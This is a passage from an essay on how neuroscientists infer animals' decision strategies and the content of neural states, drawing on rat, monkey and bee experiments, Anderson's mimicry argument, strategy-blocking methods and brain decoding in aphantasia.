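Under either rule, the rat has to add up the relevant feature of each pulse and ignore the other feature. Pagan and colleagues recorded from the frontal cortex of seven rats. As the evidence arrived, the part of the neurons' joint activity that predicted the choice moved along a roughly straight line, with left at one end and right at the other. They theorize that the position on this line corresponds to the running total.

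Each pulse pushes the activity away from its current position, possibly off the line. The circuit then brings it back to the line, perhaps at a new point. A list of numbers *i* describes the push, and another list *s* describes how the circuit turns pushes into lasting movement. The lasting movement is the dot product *s* · *i*. For the rat to follow the rule, the lasting movement has to be larger when a feature is relevant than when it isn't. A network can achieve this in three basic ways, or by combining them.

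The table gives an invented example of each. The first number in each list is for the direction along the line, and the second is for a direction off it. Arrows show the change from irrelevant to relevant.

| What changes with the rule | Push *i* | Circuit's response *s* | Immediate movement along the line | Lasting movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push along the line | (0, 1) → (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
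| Push off the line | (0, 1) → (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
| Circuit's response | (0, 1) | (1, 1) → (1, 2) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |

All three changes double the lasting effect of a pulse, but only a change in the push along the line makes a difference immediately. With the other two, the difference appears gradually as the activity returns to the line.

The rats varied widely in how quickly this difference appeared in their neurons. A single rat could also be fast for location and slow for pitch, or the reverse. This variation should also affect behaviour, because if the difference takes time to develop, the rule can have little influence on a pulse that arrives just before the rat decides. The weight that rats gave to late pulses did vary in this way among the 18 rats in the behavioural analysis. In the seven recorded rats, the neural and behavioural measures were strongly correlated in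 the predicted direction (*r* = −0.73), even though one measure used pulses from the first half of the sound and the other used pulses from the second half.

That correlation is impressive, but it rests on 14 points, two for each rat, and one rat supplied 2,047 of the 3,495 recorded neurons. The method can't distinguish a change in the push off the line from a change in the circuit's response. It therefore shows that rats vary between fast and slow selection, but doesn't identify each rat's full mechanism.

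I would classify this as a difference in mechanism rather than strategy, since all the rats seem to add up the relevant pulses and give little weight to the irrelevant feature. Someone who describes strategies in finer detail could disagree, because selecting evidence before it reaches a circuit and selecting it within the circuit are different sequences of steps. Either way, the position on the line can represent roughly the same thing in every rat, which is how far the relevant pulses favour turning right. It is less clear what the inputs represent. If the push from an input changes with the rule, the input could represent "a pulse on the right that counts". If only the circuit's response changes, the input could represent just "a pulse on the right".

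Such differences can arise even among animals trained in the same way. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* describes 40 mice that learned a visual task whose rules and stimuli never changed. Thirty of them reached at least 70% accuracy, but they learned in diverse, though systematic, ways.

### Silencing an area that follows the decision

Pagan and colleagues also found that silencing one of the frontal areas they recorded from made rats less accurate. Silencing LIP gave a surprising result. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from LIP and the motion area MT while two monkeys judged the direction of motion. They measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same, on a scale where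 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

The researchers then injected a drug that silences neurons. In MT, this reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. In LIP, over 21 sessions, the reduction was 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys developed no clear bias. The drug was still working in LIP, since monkeys that were free to look at either of two remembered targets chose the one on the affected side less often.

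This result concerns whether a signal is used, since a signal can closely follow a decision that doesn't depend on it. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the recordings meet the standard for carrying information, but the experiment casts doubt on whether the monkeys use that information for this task. The result doesn't show a difference in strategy, because the monkeys' choices and the weight they gave to motion at different times stayed much the same, and it doesn't show a difference in content either.

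Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) argued that the brain may have compensated for the loss. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, they silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two of the monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias usually faded within about 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent, and in three of the monkeys it was also weaker in later sessions.

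So LIP can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. If the monkeys kept adding up evidence while other areas took over, they used the same strategy through a different mechanism. They could also have changed strategy, and we can't tell which happened from the fading bias alone.

Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that strategy may also help explain the earlier result, because Katz and colleagues used a display with conspicuous moving elements, which may have given their monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. This is possible, but Katz and colleagues also found no effect with the standard moving dots. A better explanation seems to be that the two teams silenced different amounts of LIP, though Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation and found none.

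Other inactivation work, cited in *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making*, suggests that LIP matters more for evaluating what the animal sees than for selecting a movement. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) applies a related method to earlier visual areas. It compares choice-predicting signals before and after local silencing to separate the parts that may influence the decision from those that don't.

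### A rising signal without accumulation

Suppose that a monkey uses extrema detection. One of its neurons fires 10 times a second until an extreme sample favours right, and 50 times a second afterwards. On any one trial, its activity jumps and never climbs gradually. But the jump comes at different times on different trials. If the chance of an extreme sample is 20% in each interval for weak motion and 50% for strong motion, and we ignore extreme samples in the other direction, the average over many trials is:

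| Motion | After 1 interval | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| Strong | 30 | 40 | 45 | 48 |

The average across trials rises gradually, and faster for strong motion, as a running total would. But its intermediate values don't occur in the monkey on any single trial, so they don't represent anything to the monkey. The neuron's actual states could mean something like "right has been chosen" or "look right". Stine and colleagues warn that researchers who misidentify the strategy can similarly mistake short bursts of activity for a mechanism of integration.

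Recording many neurons at once can help. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that the evidence for accumulation in LIP came from activity averaged over many decisions, because researchers could rarely record enough neurons with similar properties at once. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* examines LIP in two monkeys whose reactions to brief pulses of motion support the view that they integrate evidence, so it has evidence about both strategy and neural activity from the same animals.

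Even if a signal climbs on single trials, the monkey may not be using it as a running total. The signal could reflect a growing readiness to respond, or the brain could compute a total while the animal relies on something else. Neuroscience News' *One Brain, Multiple and Simultaneous Alternative Decision Strategies* reports a study led by Fanny Cazettes, which found that the mouse brain can compute several decision strategies at once. On a production account, an unused total might still represent accumulated evidence if the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to that evidence. On Shea's account, the total would need to help explain success at some task, though not necessarily the one the experimenter set.

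A reader-based account gives a different answer. If the reader's job is to move the eyes to the target that earns juice, high activity could mean "the juice is on the right" whether the animal added up the evidence, waited for an extreme sample or took a snapshot. This is because each strategy leads to the same eye movement, which succeeds under the same condition.

But this answer assumes that the reader is the system that moves the eyes, which is disputed. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* notes that most studies of LIP have used eye movements as the response. It also describes experiments in which LIP neurons reflected the decision even when the monkey couldn't predict which movement it would have to make.

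In the usual task, a single eye movement shows both that a monkey has finished deciding and which direction it has chosen. A preprint from September 2026, *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026), separates the two. Zylberberg and Shadlen trained monkeys to look first at a neutral target when they had finished deciding, and only later at a target that showed the direction they had chosen. They conclude that these demands organise the decision into distinct but coordinated representations in the parietal cortex. If so, asking what "the" rising signal represents may be like asking what R represents in an animal with both a comparing reader and a stopping reader. One representation could concern whether to stop deciding, and another which way the dots are moving.

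## How strategy-blocking experiments work and what they show

The studies of monkeys, mice and rats inferred strategies largely by fitting models to behaviour. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone can't reveal how a mind stores information. Psychologists were then debating whether people store what they imagine in a picture-like format or as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson thought no behavioural experiment could settle this, because every experiment tests a representation together with the processes that act on it. A theorist can change the representation and then adjust the processes so that the predicted behaviour stays the same.

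### One behaviour, two codes

Anderson divides a task into three steps. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *s* into an internal state. A transformation, *T*, turns that state into another, and decoding, *D*, turns the second state into a response. The behaviour is then *D*(*T*(*E*(*s*))).

Suppose a rule *f* gives each state in this code its own state in a new code, and *f*⁻¹ translates back. A second system could work as follows:

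- *E*′ = *fE* (encode as before, then translate into the new code)
- *T*′ = *fTf*⁻¹ (translate back, transform as before, translate again)
- *D*′ = *Df*⁻¹ (translate back, then respond as before)

Putting the steps together gives *D*′*T*′*E*′ = *Df*⁻¹*fTf*⁻¹*fE* = *DTE*, because each *f*⁻¹*f* cancels out. The two systems respond identically to every stimulus.

For example, suppose a person sees a line tilted by 30 degrees and has to say what its tilt would be after a further turn of 60 degrees. One system for doing this stores 30, adds 60 and reports 90. Another stores double the tilt, 60, adds 120 to get 180, and halves that to report 90. The second system doesn't have to convert the stored number back to the actual tilt before adding the turn, because it can add double the turn instead.

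The new code must preserve every distinction in the old one. A system that stored only whether the tilt was above or below 45 degrees could not reliably report the right answer, whatever it did afterwards.

Anderson applied the argument to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard (1973), in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. An imagery theorist can suppose that people store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compare it with a stored letter. A propositional theorist can suppose that people store a list of the letter's lines, lengths and angles, and change the number for its orientation in equally small steps. If each step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes six steps and one tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve, so both theories predict slower answers for larger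 tilts.

### Replies from timing, plausibility and neural data

Anderson argues that the extra translation need not make the mimicking system take longer, because the system could run faster and finish each step when the original finishes the corresponding one. We could rule this out only if we knew how fast the brain can carry out each step.

Zenon Pylyshyn, who also favoured propositions, rejected Anderson's pessimism. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, distinguishes theories that merely predict the same behaviour, which he calls weakly equivalent, from theories that also agree about the steps that produce it. Suppose two theories predict the same reaction times, one from an equation and the other from the number of operations the system performs. Pylyshyn says any psychologist would prefer the second. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he regarded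 evidence about the relative complexity of processes as the main way to choose between such theories.

This is a good reply to a theorist who adjusts the timing by hand, but it doesn't help with the tilted letters, because both theories derive the reaction times from the number of steps. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) denied an earlier step in the argument, that an invertible rule must connect the states of rival theories. He maintained that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

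Anderson himself thought plausibility could narrow the choice. One version of the programming language LISP stored symbols in lists, but its designers added arrays and strings because lists were inefficient for some kinds of information. Brains may have specialised formats for similar reasons. If people matched complicated pictures as fast as simple ones, but matched long descriptions more slowly than short ones, a theorist who believed in a single format would have to say that people hold back some processing power when matching descriptions. Anderson called that arrangement outrageously inefficient. He concluded that such evidence might show that there are two formats, but not what they are.

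He also made an exception for decisive physiological data, but doubted that anyone would obtain them soon. For instance, the right hemisphere's advantage in spatial tasks could mean that it stores pictures, that it stores propositions about what people see, or only that it contains the procedures for using either. Hauk and Tschentscher (2013), in *The Body of Evidence*, argue that brain measurements, like behaviour, mix representations with processes. If the word "hammer" activates the motor cortex, the activity could be part of understanding the word, or the person could have understood it already and then imagined using a hammer. Measurements with millisecond precision can help separate early from late activity, but even early activity may play no part in understanding.

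### Why a difference in code is not a difference in content

In the tilted-line example, doubling the stored number changes the code but not the information. One system's 30 and the other's 60 both carry the information that the line is tilted by 30 degrees. On both production and reading accounts of content, the two states can represent the same tilt, much as "30 degrees" and "one twelfth of a turn" describe the same angle. So Anderson's argument casts doubt on claims about format more than on claims about content.

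The content of an animal's internal states is in doubt when two strategies track different properties that coincide in the task. For example, if all the dots are the same size, a simple rule translates the states of an animal that counts them into the states of one that measures their area. No rule can do this for every display once the dots vary in size. Anderson's guarantee of identical behaviour then no longer applies, so an experimenter who varies the dots' size may find out whether the animal was tracking number or area.

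A theorist could still defend the rejected hypothesis by adding to it, for example by proposing that an animal measuring area also stores the size of each dot and divides the area by it. But this assumes the animal has additional information, which experimenters can test with further displays.

### Four ways to block a strategy

Experimenters can change the stimuli so that a strategy's cue becomes useless or misleading. *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* (Dollé, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which rats learned to swim to a platform in a pool. A cue marked the platform, and landmarks around the pool also indicated its position, so a rat could reach it by following either the cue or the landmarks. The experimenters then moved the platform and its cue to the opposite side. About half of the intact rats swam straight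 to the cue, and the others went first to the platform's old position.

A test that sets two cues against each other shows which one an animal follows, but the animal may have learned both. *Counting insects* describes experiments with honeybees that had learned to find a feeder after passing a number of landmarks. When distance and number indicated different places, most bees went by the distance they had flown, while a minority searched near the landmark with the right number. Later laboratory experiments controlled for the other cues, and the bees learned the number of landmarks, up to about four. An experimenter who ran only the conflict test might have concluded that most bees learn nothing about number.

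A second task can occupy something that a strategy needs. For example, repeating a word aloud makes it hard to count silently. But interference between two tasks doesn't show exactly what they share. Some researchers found that people remember two sets of visual material less well than one visual set and one spoken set, and took this to mean that vision has its own format. Anderson replied that two visible objects are also more alike in content, since both have a colour, a shape and a size, so people might confuse them even if all memories had the same format.

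Experimenters can also inactivate part of the brain with a drug, a lesion or a magnetic pulse, but the effects can reach further than they intend. Hauk and Tschentscher note that the activity caused by magnetic stimulation may spread to connected areas, and that lesions can disrupt distant areas or lead the brain to reorganise. Local anaesthetics such as lidocaine silence the region's own cells and also nerve fibres that only pass through it. If experimenters make a lesion before training, they also can't tell whether the animal failed to learn something or learned it and failed to retrieve it. Temporarily inactivating the region during the test avoids this problem.

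The effect of blocking a brain region can depend on whether the block is permanent or temporary. *Hippocampus and Two-Way Active Avoidance Conditioning* (Wang, Bast and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods in a task where rats hear a tone and must cross to the other side of a box to avoid a shock. Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory of places, tends to help rats learn this task. The classical explanation is that a healthy rat remembers receiving a shock on the side it is now supposed to enter. But Wang and colleagues found that permanent lesions and temporary inactivation had contrasting effects.

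Finally, experimenters can tell people which strategy to use or avoid. *Perspective-Taking* mentions the effect of instructions on how people respond when they inspect mental images. This method is easy to use, but it depends on people being able and willing to control the strategy. Someone who uses a strategy automatically may believe they have stopped. Instructions can also suggest what result the experimenter expects, so the results are more convincing when an independent sign, such as a characteristic pattern of errors, shows that the strategy has changed.

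### The inference and where it can fail

Suppose people have to say how many dots appeared on a screen while they repeat a word aloud. Strategy A is to count silently, and strategy B is to estimate the number from what they see. X is the state of a number register like the one Shea describes. An experimenter who wants to know whether X depends on silent counting could reason as follows:

1. People do the task by A or by B.
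2. The block disables A.
3. The block spares B and X.
4. Performance survives the block.
5. Performance during the block still depends on X.
6. So X can support the task without A.

If this is right, X can't represent something like "the last word in my silent count" during the block, because people are not counting and X still helps them answer correctly. If X helps in the same way when nothing is blocked, a content such as "eight dots" could explain its contribution in both conditions. Separate evidence is needed to show that X does help in the same way, since its role could change when counting is blocked.

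The premises can fail in several ways. One is that the list of strategies may be incomplete. People might, for example, see the dots in groups of three and multiply. MaBouDi and colleagues describe an example from their earlier work, in which they trained bees to choose between shapes by relative size. The bees did well, and an unrewarded test seemed to confirm that they had learned the rule. But the order of their choices showed that partway through training they had switched to a simpler strategy, returning to a shape if it had just given them a reward and leaving it if it hadn't.

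Even a single strategy on the list may cover more than one method. A rat that goes to a remembered place might plan a route over a map, or it might have learned separately which way to head from each location. Dollé and colleagues simulated both. When the hidden platform moved every four trials, intact rats were slow to find it on the first trial after the move and much quicker on the next few. Only the simulation with a map reproduced this rapid improvement. The two methods involve different internal states, although an experimenter might call both "place learning".

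The second premise fails if the block is incomplete. People could count in the gaps between repetitions of the word, just as monkeys with part of LIP silenced might still use the rest of it. Performance that survives the block would then be no evidence that the task can be done without A.

Blocking a strategy can also impair processes it is meant to leave intact. Repeating a word is distracting and might make people look at the dots less carefully, which would make their estimates worse even if they had never counted. Researchers therefore often add a control task that is equally demanding but doesn't occupy the same resource, such as tapping a foot. If performance drops only when people repeat the word, that is better evidence that they were counting.

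Blocking a strategy can seem to leave performance unchanged because the measure is too coarse. If the display has only two or three dots, almost any method will work. An average can also hide differences between subjects, as it would in the experiment with the moved platform, where half the rats followed the cue and half relied on place. A drop in performance when strategy A is blocked wouldn't show that people had relied on A alone, because two strategies can work better together than either does by itself.

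The fifth premise requires evidence that people use X, not just a recording that shows X unchanged. To get that evidence, the experimenter would have to alter the register while the strategy is blocked and see whether the answers change accordingly. Few experiments both block the strategy and alter the register, so many show only that a state is still present when a strategy is unavailable.

Blocking a strategy may also cause the subject to adopt a new one. People who are prevented from counting in words, for example, might start counting on their fingers. The experimenter would then learn what people can do without counting in words, not what they did before the block. The monkeys whose bias faded while LIP was still silenced may also have adopted a new strategy.

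Dollé and colleagues make a similar prediction about rats with damage to the hippocampus. Such rats are slow to learn the position of a hidden platform that never moves. In the simulation, a system without the map does worse over the first ten trials, but with enough practice it catches up by learning to steer by visible landmarks. An experimenter who tested only well-practised animals would see equal performance produced by different means, so the first few trials after a block are usually the most informative. Unrewarded tests also help, because they give animals less opportunity to learn a new solution during the test.

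### Rats that learned a place or a turn

Packard and McGaugh (1996) blocked strategies in two ways at once. *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes how they trained rats in a plus-shaped maze, always starting them from the same arm and putting food in the same goal arm. Suppose the rat starts in the south and the food is in the west. The rat could learn to go to the west arm, which it can recognise from the surrounding room, or to turn left. Both strategies take it to the food on every training trial.

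On a probe trial, the experimenters started the rat from the north arm, opposite its usual starting point. A rat that goes to the familiar place turns right into the west arm, while a rat that repeats its usual turn goes left into the east arm. They ran one probe on day 8, after seven days of training, and another on day 16. Before each probe, they injected either lidocaine or a harmless solution into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits.

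| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless solution | Mostly went to the place | Mostly repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No clear preference | Mostly repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Mostly went to the place | Mostly went to the place |

The untreated rats changed strategy with practice. Early on, silencing the hippocampus removed rats' preference for the place without revealing a turning habit, which suggests the habit was not yet strong enough to guide them. By day 16, silencing the hippocampus made little difference, but silencing the caudate nucleus made rats go to the place again.

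The injection probably didn't create this strategy. The rats had no chance to learn where the food was between the injection and the probe, so they must already have known. They had kept the memory of the place for some time after it stopped controlling where they went. But the experiment doesn't show whether the memory was active on ordinary trials by day 16 or became active only when the habit failed.

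The new starting point was needed to tell the two strategies apart. If the rats had started from the usual arm on day 16, both strategies would have led to the food. Rats with a silenced hippocampus would presumably have reached it by turning left, and rats with a silenced caudate nucleus by going to the west arm. Someone who measured only how often the rats found food might have concluded that neither region mattered.

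The results support a difference in content as well as in strategy. "The food is in the west arm" and "turn left" guide the rat equally well during training, but only the first explains why a rat starting from the north turns right. If the place memory could still guide a rat correctly on day 16, the simplest view is that it still represented the place, even though habit usually decided the turn. This view could also fit a theory that ties content to past success, because the memory had helped the rat find food in the first week.

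Packard and McGaugh silenced whole regions and inferred what those regions did from where the rats went. The hippocampus contains many states, and the experiment doesn't identify the one that carried the memory. Lidocaine may also have silenced fibres running between other regions. But the two injections had different effects on different days, which counts against a general disturbance, since a confused rat would not have followed either strategy so consistently.

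### Bees that used something other than number

An experiment by MaBouDi and colleagues shows what changing the stimuli can reveal. They trained honeybees to choose displays with either more or fewer shapes. During training, a bee saw four displays at a time, two correct ones with sugar solution and two incorrect ones with bitter quinine. Training continued until the bee made at least eight correct choices out of ten, which took about 41 choices on average. The tests offered only water, so the bees couldn't learn from them which display was right.

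In the training displays, three properties tended to rise with the number of shapes: edge length, the size of the region the shapes covered, and spatial frequency, or how much an image alternates between light and dark. In one test, every display had two shapes but some had more of all three properties, so a bee that relied on number alone should have had no preference. But bees trained to choose more shapes preferred the displays with more of these properties, and bees trained to choose fewer preferred those with less. They did so in 67.5% of their choices.

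That result shows that the bees had learned at least one of the other cues. They could still have learned something about number, since number gave them no guidance in that test. The test with two shapes against three is more informative because the number rule conflicted with the other cues. The bees followed the other cues in 63.3% of their choices, a drop of only 4.2 percentage points from the test where number gave no guidance. If number had strongly influenced their choices, the drop should have been much larger. The comparison is rough, because the displays in the two tests may not have differed equally in the other properties, but it gives little sign that number mattered to these bees.

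These results don't show that bees can't represent number. MaBouDi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Leibovich and Henik tested human adults, who can certainly count, and made cues such as area nearly independent of the number of dots. Those irrelevant cues still accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour. The bee tests changed edge length, covered region and spatial frequency together, so we can't tell which of the three a bee used. The state that guided its choice could have represented any of them, or something they have in common, such as how busy the display looked.

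MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine neurons. Seven respond to different levels of spatial frequency, one combines their signals into a decision, and one adjusts the connections after reward or punishment. The model doesn't count, yet it reproduced the behaviour of bees in an earlier study by Howard and colleagues. It applied the rule to new shapes and larger numbers, and it treated a blank display as less than one shape. Howard and colleagues had taken the bees' response to blank displays as evidence that bees understand zero. A blank display has no alternation between light and dark, so it has the lowest spatial frequency as well as the lowest number of shapes.

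The model proves that the earlier behaviour didn't require counting. A model that counts could also have matched the bees' behaviour, so the result doesn't establish that they used spatial frequency. The spatial-frequency model is mainly useful for identifying a strategy that future experiments have to block.

In *Reply to comment on Howard et al. (2019)*, Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2020) defended the claim that bees can count against an earlier critique of three of their papers. Zanon and colleagues replied more directly to the worry about spatial frequency in *Stimuli that fit* (2026). According to Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, they re-examined the displays based on what a honeybee can see. Bees have much blurrier vision than people, so an analysis of the printed image may overstate cues that bees can't detect. Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic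 math* quotes their conclusion that a purely frequency-based mechanism can't explain the bees' choices.

This is a stronger objection to the nine-neuron model than to the tests. The model takes spatial frequency as its input, so it matters whether bees can detect the differences. But the bees in the tests did prefer displays that broke the number rule, and blurry vision alone doesn't explain why they would do that if they were counting. In a statement printed in Apimondia's *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026), the researchers claim only that *some* proposed low-level explanations, such as spatial frequency, are "not sufficient" to account for the behaviour. Edge length and the size of the covered region may need separate treatment. Both groups may also be right about their own bees, since the two sets of bees learned under different conditions.

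MaBouDi and colleagues recommend that experimenters vary all the non-numerical cues during training and then test them all together without reward. Testing one cue at a time isn't enough, because an animal that has learned several can fall back on another. In a study of bumblebees, they showed each bee ten displays at once, including pairs with the same number of shapes but different edge lengths, areas or spatial frequencies. They found no evidence in the bees' choices that the bees relied on these cues.

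Even that doesn't establish that bumblebees count. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* reports, from videos of their flights, that they inspect the items one by one and return to an item they have already checked less than 1% of the time. But displays with more items also take longer to scan, so a bee could remember how long the inspection lasted without registering how many items it saw. An experimenter could separate number from duration by making some items slower to inspect than others, so that a display with fewer items took longer to scan.

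Tests that cross from one sense to another are harder to pass without using number. MaBouDi and colleagues mention monkeys that saw shapes and heard tones in a random order, then chose a picture with as many squares as there had been shapes and tones in total. Edge length and spatial frequency can't help with tones, but duration could unless the experimenter also varied the timing.

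## What visual cortex represents in people who report no mental imagery

Unlike rats and bees, people can tell an experimenter how they did a task, but their reports sometimes make it harder to work out what strategy they used. Between 1% and 4% of people have aphantasia, which means that they can't deliberately form visual images, or can form only very faint ones. When they try to picture a sunrise, they know what they are thinking about but see little or nothing in their mind's eye. Yet they often do well on tasks that seem to require a mental picture. They may have some kind of image that they don't report, or they may use another strategy. Brain scans have made it harder to choose between these explanations, because the visual cortex of people with aphantasia carries information about things they say they can't picture.

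### Normal scores without reported images

Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, traces the puzzle to Francis Galton, who was astonished in 1880 that many scientists denied having mental images and yet could describe what they had seen in lifelike detail. Most researchers now diagnose aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ). People rate the vividness of sixteen images from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision), so scores range from 16 to 80. Researchers disagree on how low a score indicates aphantasia, with cut-offs ranging from 23 to 32.

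Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia*, compared 20 people with aphantasia and 20 with typical imagery on five tests. In the mental rotation test, people decided whether two figures made of cubes were the same shape at different angles. The groups were equally accurate, and both took longer when the angle between the figures was larger, as if they were turning one figure to match the other. The 17 people with the lowest possible VVIQ score were slower than the typical imagers, but Pounder and colleagues urge caution because they ran many additional tests on this subgroup.

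### Five explanations

Phillips reviews four explanations before offering his own. One is that people with aphantasia have ordinary visual images but describe them unusually. This is possible because the questionnaire gives them no common standard for "vague" or "vivid". But many of them report normal imagery in other senses, which gives them something to compare their visual imagery with. Phillips, for example, has aphantasia and can imagine sounds quite vividly.

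Another explanation is that these people do form visual images but fail to notice them. If so, it is hard to see why their introspection would fail for visual images but work for imagined sounds.

The images might instead be unconscious, guiding behaviour without the person experiencing them. Phillips thinks physiological evidence counts against all three views. Kay and colleagues found that typical imagers' pupils respond to imagined bright shapes, while those of people with aphantasia don't. Wicken and colleagues found that frightening stories hardly changed how much people with aphantasia sweated, although frightening pictures did. Keogh and Pearson showed a red pattern to one eye and a green pattern to the other, which makes people see the two alternately. Typical imagers tended to see first whichever pattern they had just imagined, but people with aphantasia didn't.

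The fourth explanation is that people with aphantasia have no imagery and use other strategies, such as putting what they see into words. Some evidently do use other strategies. Most people remember vertical and horizontal lines better than slanted ones, but Keogh and colleagues found no such advantage in people with aphantasia, who may have been remembering labels like "two o'clock". A man known as MX, who lost his imagery later in life, did worse on a memory task when he had to keep saying "the", but not when he had to tap a pattern. People with typical imagery show the reverse. But when MX rotated letters in his mind, his brain produced the same electrical signature of rotation as other people's. So one person may use words for one task and something more like an image for another.

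Phillips thinks aphantasia usually involves losing visual-object imagery and keeping spatial imagery. Visual-object imagery presents how things look, including their colour, brightness and texture. Spatial imagery presents where things are and how they are shaped or oriented, in a schematic form that may be no more visual than tactile. Brain damage can take away either kind and leave the other. Spatial imagery is enough for rotating a figure, but it wouldn't make a person's pupils shrink or lead them to favour a red pattern over a green one. Someone with only spatial imagery could also truthfully deny having pictures in the mind's eye.

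This view explains more of the evidence than the other four, and questionnaires in which people with aphantasia rate their spatial imagery as highly as other people do also support it. Its main weakness is that it is so broad that almost any strategy that doesn't involve words would fit, because Phillips counts schematic pictures, imagined touch and imagined hand movements as spatial imagery. He accepts that much work remains to find out which kinds are present.

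### Decoding stripes that nobody reports seeing

In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of imagined patterns in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery while the participants either looked at coloured stripes or tried to imagine them. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in neural activity.

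A decoder could tell from this activity which pattern a person was trying to imagine, and it worked equally well in both groups. But the groups differed in three ways:

- In aphantasia, the signal was on the unexpected side of the brain. Each half of the primary visual cortex normally handles the opposite side of the visual field, but this signal was on the same side.
- Cross-decoding between seeing and imagining worked in typical imagers and failed in people with aphantasia.
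- The visual cortex of people with aphantasia also responded less strongly to stripes they actually saw.

In *Mind blindness decoded*, Matson quotes Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, as saying that people with aphantasia seem to have images of a sort, but that these are too weak or distorted to become conscious. This is one interpretation of the results, which concern only the information in visual cortex and the form it takes.

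Successful decoding shows that the activity depends on what the person is trying to imagine. This meets the weakest of Baker and colleagues' three standards for representation, but doesn't establish what the activity represents. It could represent red stripes, or something that goes along with trying to imagine them, such as the word "red" or a plan to look in a certain direction. Phillips cites an experiment by Vetter and colleagues in which the early visual cortex of blindfolded people carried information about sounds they heard or imagined. Chang and colleagues didn't track eye movements in the scanner, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*. Some people with aphantasia say they remember a line's direction by tracing it with their eyes, and even small eye movements could affect activity in visual cortex.

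### What cross-decoding adds

A simple example shows how a pattern can be decodable and still fail to cross-decode. Suppose we measure two patches of visual cortex and get these invented values:

| Condition | Red stripes | Green stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Imagining, typical imager | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Trying to imagine, aphantasia | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

A decoder trained on activity during seeing could learn to output "red" when the first patch is more active and "green" when the second is. It would be correct for the typical imager. In aphantasia the two patches are always equally active, so comparing them could not distinguish the colors. But a new decoder could always distinguish them by adding the two values and outputting "red" for a sum of 2 and "green" for a sum of 4.

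The last row carries as much information about colour as the others, but in a different code. The code can change without changing the content, as in the system that stored double the tilt of a line. So failed cross-decoding doesn't show that the state in aphantasia is about something other than the stripes, though it does remove one reason for thinking that the content is the same.

Successful cross-decoding is better evidence of shared content, because whatever the decoder detects must be present in both seeing and imagining. A decoder trained on people looking at red stripes is unlikely to be detecting an instruction to imagine red, since looking requires no such instruction. It could still be detecting any of several things that seeing and imagining share, such as the colour, its name or where the person is attending. Live Science's *People who can't 'see with their mind's eye' have different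 wiring* quotes Pearson as saying that in typical imagers the signals from seeing and imagining overlap enough for the algorithm to confuse them.

Cross-decoding also bears on what could read the state. An area that interprets the activity of visual cortex in a fixed way would treat the typical imager's pattern as it treats a seen one. It could make nothing of the pattern in aphantasia, or would misinterpret it. The unexpected side of the signal raises the same problem. Activity in the left half of the primary visual cortex normally means that something is on the right. If later areas read the signal in the usual way, they would put the imagined stripes on the wrong side. Either the state misrepresents where the stripes are, or its readers, if it has any, use another code. (Phillips describes the signal as spreading over both halves of the brain, in which case it might not indicate a side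 at all.)

The experiment doesn't show that anything else in the brain uses this state. People were trying to imagine stripes, not using them to answer a question, so there was no successful performance for the state to help explain. On Shea's theory, the state would have content only if it helped with some other task.

The weaker response to seen stripes might also help explain why cross-decoding failed. A decoder trained on a weak signal may not learn the seeing pattern well, and would then perform poorly on imagining even if the two patterns matched. With only 14 people in the aphantasia group, a modest overlap would be easy to miss.

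### The case for unconscious imagery

In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues argue that most people with aphantasia have mental images they don't experience. They compare the condition to blindsight, in which people with brain damage deny seeing something but can answer questions about it correctly when they have to choose from given options.

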